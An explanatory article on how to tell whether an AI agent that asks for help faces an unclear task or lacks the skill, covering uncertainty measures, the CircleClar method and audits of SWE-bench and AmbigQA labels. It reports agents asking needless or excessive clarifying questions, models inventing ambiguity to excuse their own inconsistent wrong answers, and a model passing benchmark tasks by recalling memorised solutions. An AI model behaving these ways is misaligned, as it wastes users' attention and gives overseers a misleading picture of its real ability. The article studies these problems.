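# Telling an unclear task from an unskilled agent when an AI asks for help

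## What a request for help can mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a database connection. Sometimes an agent stops and asks a person for help. The user's request may have left something out, or the agent may lack the skill to do the task. These problems can look identical from the outside, but the user can fix an unclear request by adding a few words. If the agent lacks the skill, it needs better training or someone else has to do the work.

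*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) introduces CLUES, a method for telling an unclear request from an agent's lack of skill, with a question an epidemiologist might ask an agent that has access to medical records: "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" "Over 18" could mean a patient's age now or the age at diagnosis. Someone diagnosed at six who is now forty counts under the first reading but not the second. Atopic dermatitis usually begins in childhood, so the two totals could be far apart, and an agent that notices this has good reason to ask which reading is meant. But an agent might also ask for help because it cannot write the database query under either reading. It may be unable to identify which diagnosis codes cover the disease, or it may keep failing to link the table of patients to the table of diagnoses.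 If the user replies "age at diagnosis", an agent that lacked only this detail can finish, but one that could not write the query still can't.

### Forms of deferral

Deferral, in the broad sense, means that an agent stops acting alone and turns to a person, by asking, declining or handing over the task.

A clarifying question requests information about what the user wants, which the user can supply without doing the task. "Age now, or age at diagnosis?" is a clarifying question, but "How do I link the patients table to the diagnoses table?" asks the user to do part of the agent's job. Abstention means declining to give an answer or result. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to hedged half-answers. In a handover, the agent passes the task, or the checking of it, to a person or a more capable system.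 Usage of the word "deferral" varies, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for handover. The paper treats clarification separately because an agent that asks a question stays in control of the task.

An agent can also notice the gap, state an assumption and carry on. For instance, it might report a total and note that it counted patients who are over 18 today. This differs from deferral because the agent doesn't stop, and from blindness because it noticed the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long report, categorises this behaviour separately from asking and from showing no sign of having noticed. An observer who counted only questions would not distinguish an agent that stated its assumption from one that never noticed the gap.

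### Clear or unclear, able or unable

A task is underspecified when its description leaves open something that changes which result is correct. The description may be ambiguous, meaning that its wording allows several readings with different correct results, or it may omit a detail or contradict itself. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified only if its words and the available context together don't determine a single intended course of action. So the dermatitis question is unclear on its own, but clear in a department whose written convention is to count age at first diagnosis, provided the agent can read the convention.

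An agent has a capability gap when it lacks the skill, knowledge or tools to do a task, even if the task is fully specified. Either problem can occur without the other, so there are four combinations: an unclear task, a capability gap, both or neither.

| | Agent able | Agent unable |
|---|---|---|
| **Task clear** | Do the task | Look up what is missing if possible; otherwise hand over or abstain |
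| **Task unclear** | Ask a clarifying question | Ask, and also disclose the gap and hand over |

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's recommendations for their database system are nearly the same as the four responses in the table, but with human review of the output instead of handover.

In the bottom right corner, the request is unclear and the agent also lacks the ability to carry it out. If the agent asks which age the user means, gets an answer and then fails anyway, it has wasted the user's attention, so it should mention both problems at once. Ability can also depend on what the user means. Calculating current age takes only a date of birth, while calculating age at diagnosis also requires finding each patient's first record of the disease. An agent might manage only one of these, and then nobody can tell whether there is a capability gap until the user answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang,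 Tomov et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between world ambiguity, the answers a question allows, and model ambiguity, the part of those answers that a given model has learned and can supply.

### Cause, stated reason and warrant

People who study deferral often don't distinguish between what caused a request for help, the reason the agent gave, and whether the request was warranted.

The cause of a request for help depends on what would have happened if the situation had been different. If adding "at diagnosis" to the original request would have let the agent finish, the missing words stopped it. The agent's stated reason is just text it produced and may not match the cause. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) warn in *Position* that a model may ask for information it already has because its training data contained such questions in similar places.

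Whether a request for help is justified depends on what it could achieve. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a set of design principles from Meta, says an agent should clarify "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". That test is usable, but it leaves out the burden of interrupting someone. Lin and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the agent asks only if the information it expects to gain outweighs the burden of the interaction. In their rule for handover, the agent passes the case to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the burden of asking. An agent can therefore be very unsure and still be right to carry on, if the person would do no better. Timing also matters, because help that arrives after an irreversible step may be of little use.

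Agents can ask for too much clarification or too little. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with controlled gaps in their instructions, used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions. In trials where the agent asked questions, the judge flagged over-clarifying in 38% of those with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and under-clarifying in 31% of those with Google's Gemini models. These results describe faults in the questions but don't show what caused them.

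A request for help can be warranted even when the agent's stated reason for asking is not the actual cause. Suppose the dermatitis agent fails four times to link its tables and then asks whether "over 18" means age now or age at diagnosis. It stopped because of a capability gap but gives ambiguity as the reason. The question is still warranted, since the total depends on the answer. An observer who checked only whether the question was warranted would give the agent full marks without learning why it stopped.

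### Causes on neither side

Many stops have nothing to do with unclear wording or missing skill. The agent may have written a correct query but lack permission to run it on patient records. The database server may be down, which would stop any agent, however good. (An agent that never had a database connection has a capability gap, because it lacks a tool.) Or there may be several equally good answers, such as a table or a chart of the same totals. The user may prefer one, but none would be wrong. Wen and colleagues add another reason, which is that an answer might compromise safety or privacy, as a list of patients by name would.

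Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often an agent stops because a task is unclear. The company sampled 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its coding agent, and had its model Claude classify the reasons for stopping. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for only 13% of stops. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% were for diagnostic information or test results, 12% for missing credentials or access, and 11% for approval. Inability is not among the five reasons listed. Perhaps it is rare, but it could also have been counted under the other labels, since an agent stuck on a bug can easily offer its user a choice between approaches. The labels also do not show whether a stop was warranted, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

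Some stops have more than one cause, so no single label fits them. In a separate post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes an agent that is filing travel expenses when the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent does not know the limit, but the expense policy is on a shared drive, so it asks whether it should fetch the policy. The agent lacks knowledge but is asking for permission, which the user can give without knowing the limit.

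### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers already have two terms that seem to fit this problem. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted, so no amount of training lets a model predict a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which is 5. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 6. The digit isn't random, and more training could correct the answer. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore usually called irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty reducible. Lin and colleagues class an underspecified instruction as aleatoric, with clarification as the remedy, and missing knowledge as epistemic, with retrieval or handover as the remedy.

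Researchers often measure uncertainty with entropy, which describes how spread out a set of possible answers is. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. One certain answer gives 0 bits, two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and a 90/10 split gives about 0.47. For language, it makes sense to compute entropy over meanings rather than strings, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

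A standard formula divides entropy between the two kinds. Imagine many versions of the dermatitis agent, all plausible given the training data but not identical:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, and $\theta$ identifies one version of the model. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average spread of answers within each version. The last term, the mutual information, is the epistemic part and measures how much the versions differ. Suppose every version gives the same two totals equal probability. The entropy is then 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. The entropy is also 1 bit if half the versions put all their probability on one total and half on the other, but now it is all epistemic. A deployed language model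 is a single version. Lin and colleagues point out that treating it as the only candidate sets the last term to zero, so the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

Better estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem, because the definitions fit it badly. If a model must answer at once, the ambiguity of "over 18" is irreducible, since no further training would reveal which age this user had in mind. If the model can ask the user, one question removes the ambiguity. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard introduction, notes that neither notion is absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) attributes the confusion to the way the two terms combine separate properties, where uncertainty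 comes from and whether anyone can reduce it.

Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the pair is unsuitable for agents that talk to users. One reason they give is that the definitions conflict even in toy examples. If a learner has worked out that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, researchers who define epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between candidate models say it is at its maximum (the second 1-bit case above), while those who count the remaining candidates say it is close to its minimum. Estimates of the two kinds also tend to rise and fall together in practice. They cite experiments on image classifiers and similar systems that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

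At any given moment, what the user has typed so far limits what a chatbot can predict, so the remaining uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask a follow-up question, so the same uncertainty also looks epistemic. One proposal in the engineering literature is to call it epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and aleatoric from then on. Under this definition, the label can't help the agent decide whether to ask, because it depends on that decision.

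They propose starting from the interaction instead. They want researchers to study "underspecification uncertainties", which arise when the user has not made the task clear or has left out context. For example, a user might ask when the first Harry Potter film was released without naming a country, though the date depends on the country. Even an agent with enough training to answer any complete question would still face these uncertainties. They also call for work on "interactive learning", meaning which follow-up questions to ask and when to stop, and on "output uncertainties", meaning how an agent can explain in words which possibilities remain and what would settle them. They still accept the old terms, which they find useful for training and for choosing what data to collect, as long as authors define them.

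Researchers still dispute the terms. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing both terms with measures derived from the decision at hand. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) keeps the aleatoric category but splits the epistemic one in two, based on whether more data of the same kind would help.

The objection is weaker against the distinction between an unclear task and an unskilled agent, because that distinction need not depend on whether the uncertainty can be reduced. It can depend on whether the agent lacks a fact about what the user wants or the means to deliver it. Recent work has moved in this direction. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has a shopping agent report its confidence in its next action separately from its doubt about the request, since "find me a shirt" may be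 hard because many shirts are similar or because the user gave no size. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, separate ambiguous input from knowledge gaps and add a third source, the randomness with which a model picks its words. The boundary is still not perfectly clear because, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, users may themselves lack the missing context. An epidemiologist passing on a colleague's question, for example, may not know which age the colleague meant.

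### Scoring a detector

Methods for detecting unclear requests are usually evaluated by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random unclear request above a random clear one. Suppose a detector gives three unclear requests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clear ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The unclear request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

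AUROC measures only how well a score ranks cases, so a high value does not determine how high the score should be before the agent stops to ask. It also depends on which cases count as positive. Many studies of uncertainty use AUROC to test whether a score separates wrong answers from right ones. A detector can do well on that test and still be useless for telling why the agent was going to fail.

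## How ambiguity depends on what the agent knows

An agent notices that a request is unclear only if it knows enough to see a second reading. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. An agent that knows about both films needs to find out which one the user means, but an agent that knows only about the 2016 film has one answer and sees nothing unclear in the question. A lack of knowledge can also make a request look less clear than it is, as when an agent asks about a detail that a stronger agent would work out from context.

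### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Tang and colleagues define two sets of answers. The world answer set, $\mathcal{W}(x)$, contains every correct answer that a question $x$ allows under any reasonable reading, whoever is answering. The model-realisable answer set, $\mathcal{M}(x)$, contains only those correct answers that a particular model can also produce:

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \{\,y \in \mathcal{W}(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

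Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$. A language model gives every string some probability, so in practice "above zero" means "not negligible". World ambiguity is the size of $\mathcal{W}(x)$ and model ambiguity is the size of $\mathcal{M}(x)$. For the snake question, the world set has two members. The realisable set has two, one or none, depending on how many of the two voice actors the model can name. The realisable set never includes a wrong answer, even one the model gives often.

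The size of the realisable set determines how the model should respond. If the set is empty, the model should abstain. If it has one member, the model should give that answer, and if it has two or more, the model should ask which reading the user means. Two models may therefore respond differently to the same words and both be right.

To see how the realisable set varies, Tang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of trivia questions annotated with their different readings and the answer to each. They put each reading to a model ten times and counted the answer as realisable if the model returned it at least nine times. Larger models had larger realisable sets, whose size tracked the number of correct answers more closely across questions. Even the strongest model's realisable sets were, on average, much smaller than the world sets.

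This measurement is more lenient than the definition because the researchers had already spelled out each reading. A model gets credit for knowing who voiced the snake in 1967 even if it would never have thought of the older film from the bare question, and so would never have asked about it.

A model that knows more readings doesn't necessarily ask more questions, either. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but almost always answer directly when asked the question itself. A direct answer therefore doesn't show that the model knew only one reading.

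### Gaps that a stronger agent can fill

Coding agents provide some evidence that weaker agents ask for things they could have found out themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed detail from 500 real reports of software problems and had agents fix the problems with help from a simulated user, who had the full report and knew which files needed changing. An agent can find those files by searching the code, so a question about them points to weak search skills more than to a gap in the report. Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-v2, two of the weaker models, got file locations from the user in about 30% of cases, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-v2 also depended more on the locations, fixing 13% of the problems with them and 5% without, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 67% and 61%.

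The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 is an exception to the pattern, since it asked for locations least often, in 9% of cases. The prompt required every agent to interact with the user, so these percentages measure what the agents asked about rather than how often they would have chosen to ask.

The labels in the *LHAW* benchmark depend on the agent's ability. *LHAW* deletes a detail from a task and runs agents on the incomplete version. It calls the gap benign if the agents reliably succeed anyway, divergent if the results vary, and outcome-critical if the agents always fail. A gap that is outcome-critical for one agent could be benign for a better one. But an agent that doesn't ask for help may still lack the missing detail. On the benchmark's software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of the complete versions and 79% of the incomplete ones, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.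 Letting it question a simulated user didn't raise the 79%, but it asked in only 11% of trials. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials, and its success rate on incomplete tasks rose from 69% to 91%. These figures suggest that some of the missing details mattered to Claude Sonnet 4.5 too, even though it seldom asked for them.

Whether a request is still unclear can also depend on where the agent has looked. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that fill gaps in a request with habits from training instead of checking their environment, and so miss context that would have clarified it. Similarly, the department's written convention on "over 18" helps only an agent that reads it.

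A model that lacks knowledge can even ask about a distinction that doesn't exist. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that models sometimes invent an ambiguity to explain why their own wrong answers vary. But some needless questions have other causes. One fault listed in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) is asking for confirmation after correctly inferring the user's intent.

### Perceived ambiguity

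The idea that ambiguity depends on the model is a couple of years older than the two answer sets. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) called it "perceived ambiguity" in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*. In their example, a model might find a question about a "national championship" ambiguous if it knew of national championships in both tennis and golf, but clear if it knew of only one. They used the idea to choose training data in a procedure called Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA).

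APA has four stages. The model first answers a set of questions, and the researchers set aside the ones it handles wrongly. It then rewrites each of those questions to be more specific, using whatever it knows. For instance, it turned a question about the number of pages in *Brave New World* into one about the 1932 edition. The researchers compare the two versions by a quantity they call information gain:

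$$\text{InfoGain} = H(x) - H(\hat{x})$$

$H(x)$ is the entropy of the model's word-by-word predictions, averaged over the original question, and $H(\hat{x})$ is the same average for the rewrite. If the rewrite reduces the model's uncertainty by more than a set threshold, the question counts as ambiguous for that model, regardless of how humans labeled it. In the third stage, the researchers pair each ambiguous question with a request for clarification, such as "Which edition of the book are you interested in?" Finally, they train the model on these pairs, mixed with an equal number of questions it already handled correctly.

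Kim and colleagues scored the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's clarification requests that went to ambiguous questions) and recall (the share of ambiguous questions that got such a request). On questions whose answers depend on a place, Llama 2 7B scored 43.1 out of 100 after APA training on 3,088 examples, compared with 41.5 after training on all 10,036 labelled examples. When the researchers instead picked questions that humans had labelled ambiguous but that had the lowest information gain, the score fell to 35.0, below the 39.3 for a random selection. They suspect that this training taught the model to ask about questions it perceived as clear.

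These experiments used small models that are now old, but the measure has a more lasting problem. As Kim and colleagues explain, information gain stays low both when the question needs no further detail and when the model doesn't know enough to supply any. A low value therefore doesn't show whether the question was clear or the model lacked knowledge.

### CircleClar

Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, tries to recover the realisable answers so that an observer can see whether the model has none, one or several. They define a clarification as a rewritten question that spells out one reading. It is valid if it has exactly one answer and that answer is also correct for the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" has one answer but is invalid because the original question was about the snake. Clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent, however they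 are worded.

Suppose also that every correct answer has at least one valid clarification. Then answers and groups of equivalent clarifications pair off one to one. Each group has a single answer, no two groups can share an answer because they would have been one group, and no answer is left without a group. It should therefore be possible to go from an answer to a clarification and back to the same answer. CircleClar tests whether the model can do this:

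1. The model lists every answer that could be right under some reasonable reading. It does this six times, and a second model merges answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each candidate answer, the model writes a clarified question to which that candidate would be the only answer.
3. The model answers each clarified question ten times, without being shown the candidate.
4. CircleClar keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent reply and comes back at least six times out of ten.

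Suppose the lists contain Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and, by mistake, Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the 2016 film. For Murray, the model might write "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" If it then answers "Scarlett Johansson", the procedure removes Murray and keeps the other two. The procedure needs only the model's text, not its internals.

Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on two Qwen3 models and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. They used the 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 96 ambiguous database requests from the AMBROSIA collection, and AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 questions they had checked by hand because AmbigQA's labels contain errors. They compared CircleClar with a single request to list all plausible answers, with 50 separate answers to the original question, and with input clarification ensembling (ICE), which generates clarified versions of a question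 and pools the answers to them. The F1 scores below are computed this time from the overlap between the answers a method found and the model's reference set.

| Method | AmbigQA-HQ, GPT-5.4-mini | AmbigQA-HQ, GPT-5.5 | AMBROSIA, GPT-5.4-mini | AMBROSIA, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 48.6 |
| ICE | 63.9 | 77.9 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| One listing | 59.4 | 68.5 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
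| 50 answers | 55.5 | 61.8 | 36.1 | 45.5 |

CircleClar had the best score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but its advantage shrank as the models improved. Checking each candidate mainly removes wrong answers, and stronger models list fewer of them. On AmbigQA-HQ, 60% of the answers in GPT-5.4-mini's single listing were in the reference set, compared with 82% for CircleClar. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 79% and 81%. ICE did better with GPT-5.5 because it found more of the reference answers, 85% compared with 68%. CircleClar can't recover an answer that never appeared in the six lists.

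The comparison was slightly unfair to both methods. Tang and colleagues tuned ICE's cut-off for each model and dataset to get the best F1, while CircleClar used the same cut-off throughout. But they built the reference sets by having the model answer clarified questions repeatedly, which probably helped CircleClar because it checks its candidates in a similar way.

### Detecting ambiguity and choosing a response

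If CircleClar finds two or more answers, the question is ambiguous for that model, so the number of answers can serve as an ambiguity score. This score had the best overall AUROC for detecting questions with at least two realisable answers, and its lead was clearest on AmbigQA-HQ. Most of the earlier detectors performed close to chance. They included ICE, a version of APA's information gain, and INTENT-SIM, which *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses to estimate how widely a user's possible intentions vary.

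The experiment shows that the earlier detectors are poor at telling how many of a question's readings a model can answer. It didn't test whether they can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, which most of them were designed to do, because Tang and colleagues drew the test questions from ones already labelled ambiguous. A detector that recognised ambiguous wording perfectly, and did nothing else, would give every question the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5.

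CircleClar also did best in most settings at choosing whether to abstain, answer or ask. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the three kinds of case, so always choosing the same response would score one third. Explaining the rule to the model and asking it to choose brought little consistent improvement over a generic instruction. Belief-Augmented Generation, which shows the model a sample of its own answers before it decides, scored near one third in most settings.

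A method can choose the right response for the wrong reason, such as asking for clarification because it produced two answers that are both false. When Tang and colleagues also required the answers to be correct, CircleClar was generally the strongest of the methods that produce answer sets on AmbigQA-HQ, but results on the original AmbigQA were mixed.

### Problems with the rule

Under the three-way rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson". If the user meant the 1967 film, that answer is wrong, and the user can't tell from reading it. The model can't ask about a film it doesn't know, but it could say "in the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson", and the user would notice the mismatch. The rule doesn't allow for an answer that states its assumption.

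A model may also know that a reading exists without knowing its answer. If it knows there was a 1967 film but not who was in it, the realisable set still has one member, and under the rule it should answer. If it knows of both films but neither cast, it should abstain. That may be reasonable for models without tools, which are what Tang and colleagues tested. But an agent with web access can add to its realisable set by searching, so it could ask which film the user means and then look up the cast. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer, and suggest separating the two in future work. This omission is serious for telling an unclear task from an unskilled agent, because the omitted cases are those in which both problems are present.

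When the model knows two or more answers, the rule can make it ask a needless question. AmbigQA-HQ includes "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?", which has one answer in botany and another in cooking, and a reply could give both in a sentence. But *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that answers covering several readings tend to be long, and that in database work there may be no natural way to combine them. The rule also gives every reading equal weight, so it would require the model to ask for clarification even if nearly everyone who asked about the snake meant the 1967 film.

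Finally, CircleClar can't reliably catch a model's confident errors. A model that is confident the wrong actor voiced the snake will list that actor, write a clarification and return to the same wrong name. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind, where a model gave the same wrong answer in its default reply and in all 15 repeated samples. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy, a detector based on how much repeated answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for consistent ones.

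A different model may catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. An answer belongs in the realisable set only if it is both available to the model and true. CircleClar's circle tests whether the answer is available, and a second model could help check whether it is true.

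## How human annotators judge whether a task is underspecified

To test whether a method can tell an unclear task from an unskilled agent, researchers need tasks they already know to be clear or unclear. Human annotators usually decide this by reading each task and judging whether its description specifies what a correct result would look like. If they misjudge a task, a method that classifies it correctly will score lower than one that repeats their mistake.

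### The SWE-bench annotations

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark from 2023, built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of a report and the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent never sees. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix. An agent can therefore fail because it programs badly, because the report omits something, or because the tests reject a fix that works, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

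OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair tasks. The company had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers judging each task separately. To qualify, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

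OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the developers to imagine being an experienced engineer who could read the report and all of the code but couldn't ask for clarification. They rated each report on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires |
| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but one sensible interpretation |
| 2 | The report is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like |
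| 3 | The report is almost impossible to understand without more information |

The developers rated the tests on a similar scale and estimated how long the work would take an experienced engineer. If a report was too vague to solve, they were to assume that someone had explained what was wanted, but not how to do it. This way, the estimate measured difficulty separately from vagueness, and a vague task could still be rated as quick.

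OpenAI took the worst of the three developers' ratings and dropped any task that scored 2 or 3 on either scale or had another major fault. One developer's doubts were enough to remove a task. Under this rule, OpenAI judged 38.3% of the reports too vague, found that 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. It acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

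The 38.3% is the share of reports that at least one of the three developers flagged as vague, so it doesn't show how many reports most developers would find vague. If each developer had independently flagged 15% of the reports at random, about 39% would have had at least one flag, because $1 - 0.85^3 \approx 0.39$. The share would also be 39% if all three had flagged the same 39% of reports. Measuring how far the developers agreed requires their individual annotations, which OpenAI also published.

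The writer of one report in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they are missing something. They don't say whether this is a bug or how to fix it. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the maintainers settled on in a later discussion. An agent has almost no chance of producing that wording, however good it is at programming.

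The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Some of that increase came from a larger share of easy tasks. But success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. So some failures that had looked like incompetence were caused by flawed tasks or tests.

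The instructions required developers to familiarise themselves with the accepted solution before rating the report. This is a weakness, because someone who already knows the fix may find the report clearer than an agent would.

### What the annotators missed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

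They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the description hadn't specified. The other seven had miscellaneous problems. Because OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model often failed, 59.4% is not a reliable estimate of the fault rate in the rest of the benchmark. But the 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and each had passed a review by three developers, any one of whom could have removed it.

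Narrow and wide tests look alike to a failing agent, but a clarifying question would help only with wide ones. In a narrow case from the code-checking tool Pylint, a user wanted the tool to read type hints, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. The user presumably didn't care what the function was called, so the request was clear enough and the problem was in the tests. In a wide case from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description covered one bug while the tests covered three. If the user wanted all three fixed, the agent could have found out by asking.

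Success can also be misleading, because a model that remembers the solution has no reason to ask about a missing detail, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the description was complete. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

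That recommendation didn't last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of them. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In one, according to The Decoder, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. (The coding tasks in HiL-Bench also come from SWE-Bench Pro, but Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, put each one through five or six rounds of human review.)

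Between the two audits, OpenAI renamed its "wide tests" category "underspecified prompts". Both names refer to the same fault, a mismatch between what the description asks for and what the tests check. Either adding to the description or cutting the tests could fix it. Two careful annotators could therefore agree about what is wrong with a task and still disagree about whether to call it underspecified.

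### Faulty labels in AmbigQA

Labels for trivia questions can also conflict, even though the questions are short and, unlike software tasks, have no hidden tests. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* used the development set of AmbigQA, the collection that Tang and colleagues used to test CircleClar, and discarded 170 questions, about 8%, because their annotations conflicted. Of the 1,832 that remained, 58.5% were labelled ambiguous. Discarding conflicts makes the test cleaner, but it may also remove borderline questions, where deciding whether to ask is hardest.

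Tang and colleagues found several kinds of error when they checked AmbigQA by hand. Some questions labeled ambiguous weren't. For "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?", the annotators had listed the date and the place as alternative readings. For a question about who landed the first quadruple jump in figure skating, they had added the first woman to do so, which changes the question. Other questions were ambiguous but had the wrong list of readings. "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" had six clarified versions, but the answer to each was either Jim Steinman, who wrote it, or Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it. Some lists omitted plausible readings, and some answers were false.

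For AmbigQA-HQ, Tang and colleagues took 96 questions from AmbigQA and wrote four new ones. They removed interpretations that the original wording didn't support, split interpretations that still had several answers, merged duplicates and added missing interpretations.

Scores were much higher on the corrected set than on the original. CircleClar's F1 rose about 28 points from 46.6 with GPT-5.4-mini, and about 20 points from 49.3 with GPT-5.5. Scores for asking the model to list all plausible answers rose about 21 and 22 points, respectively. Tang and colleagues think errors in the original labels probably explain the difference. That seems likely, but the two sets contain different questions, and the 100 in AmbigQA-HQ may be easier. Scoring the same 96 questions against both the old and the new labels would show how much of the difference came from the labels.

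The corrections are also judgements. Tang and colleagues decided that a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software has one answer, although the original annotators had given different answers for different years. Someone who finds the question in an old log, without a date, might agree with the original annotators.

### Measuring agreement

Since nobody can look up whether a task is underspecified, researchers often check whether several annotators give it the same label. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each mark 10 out of 100 tasks as unclear. If they agree on 5 unclear tasks and 85 clear ones, their labels match 90% of the time. But if each had picked 10 tasks at random, their labels would still have matched about 82% of the time.

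Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

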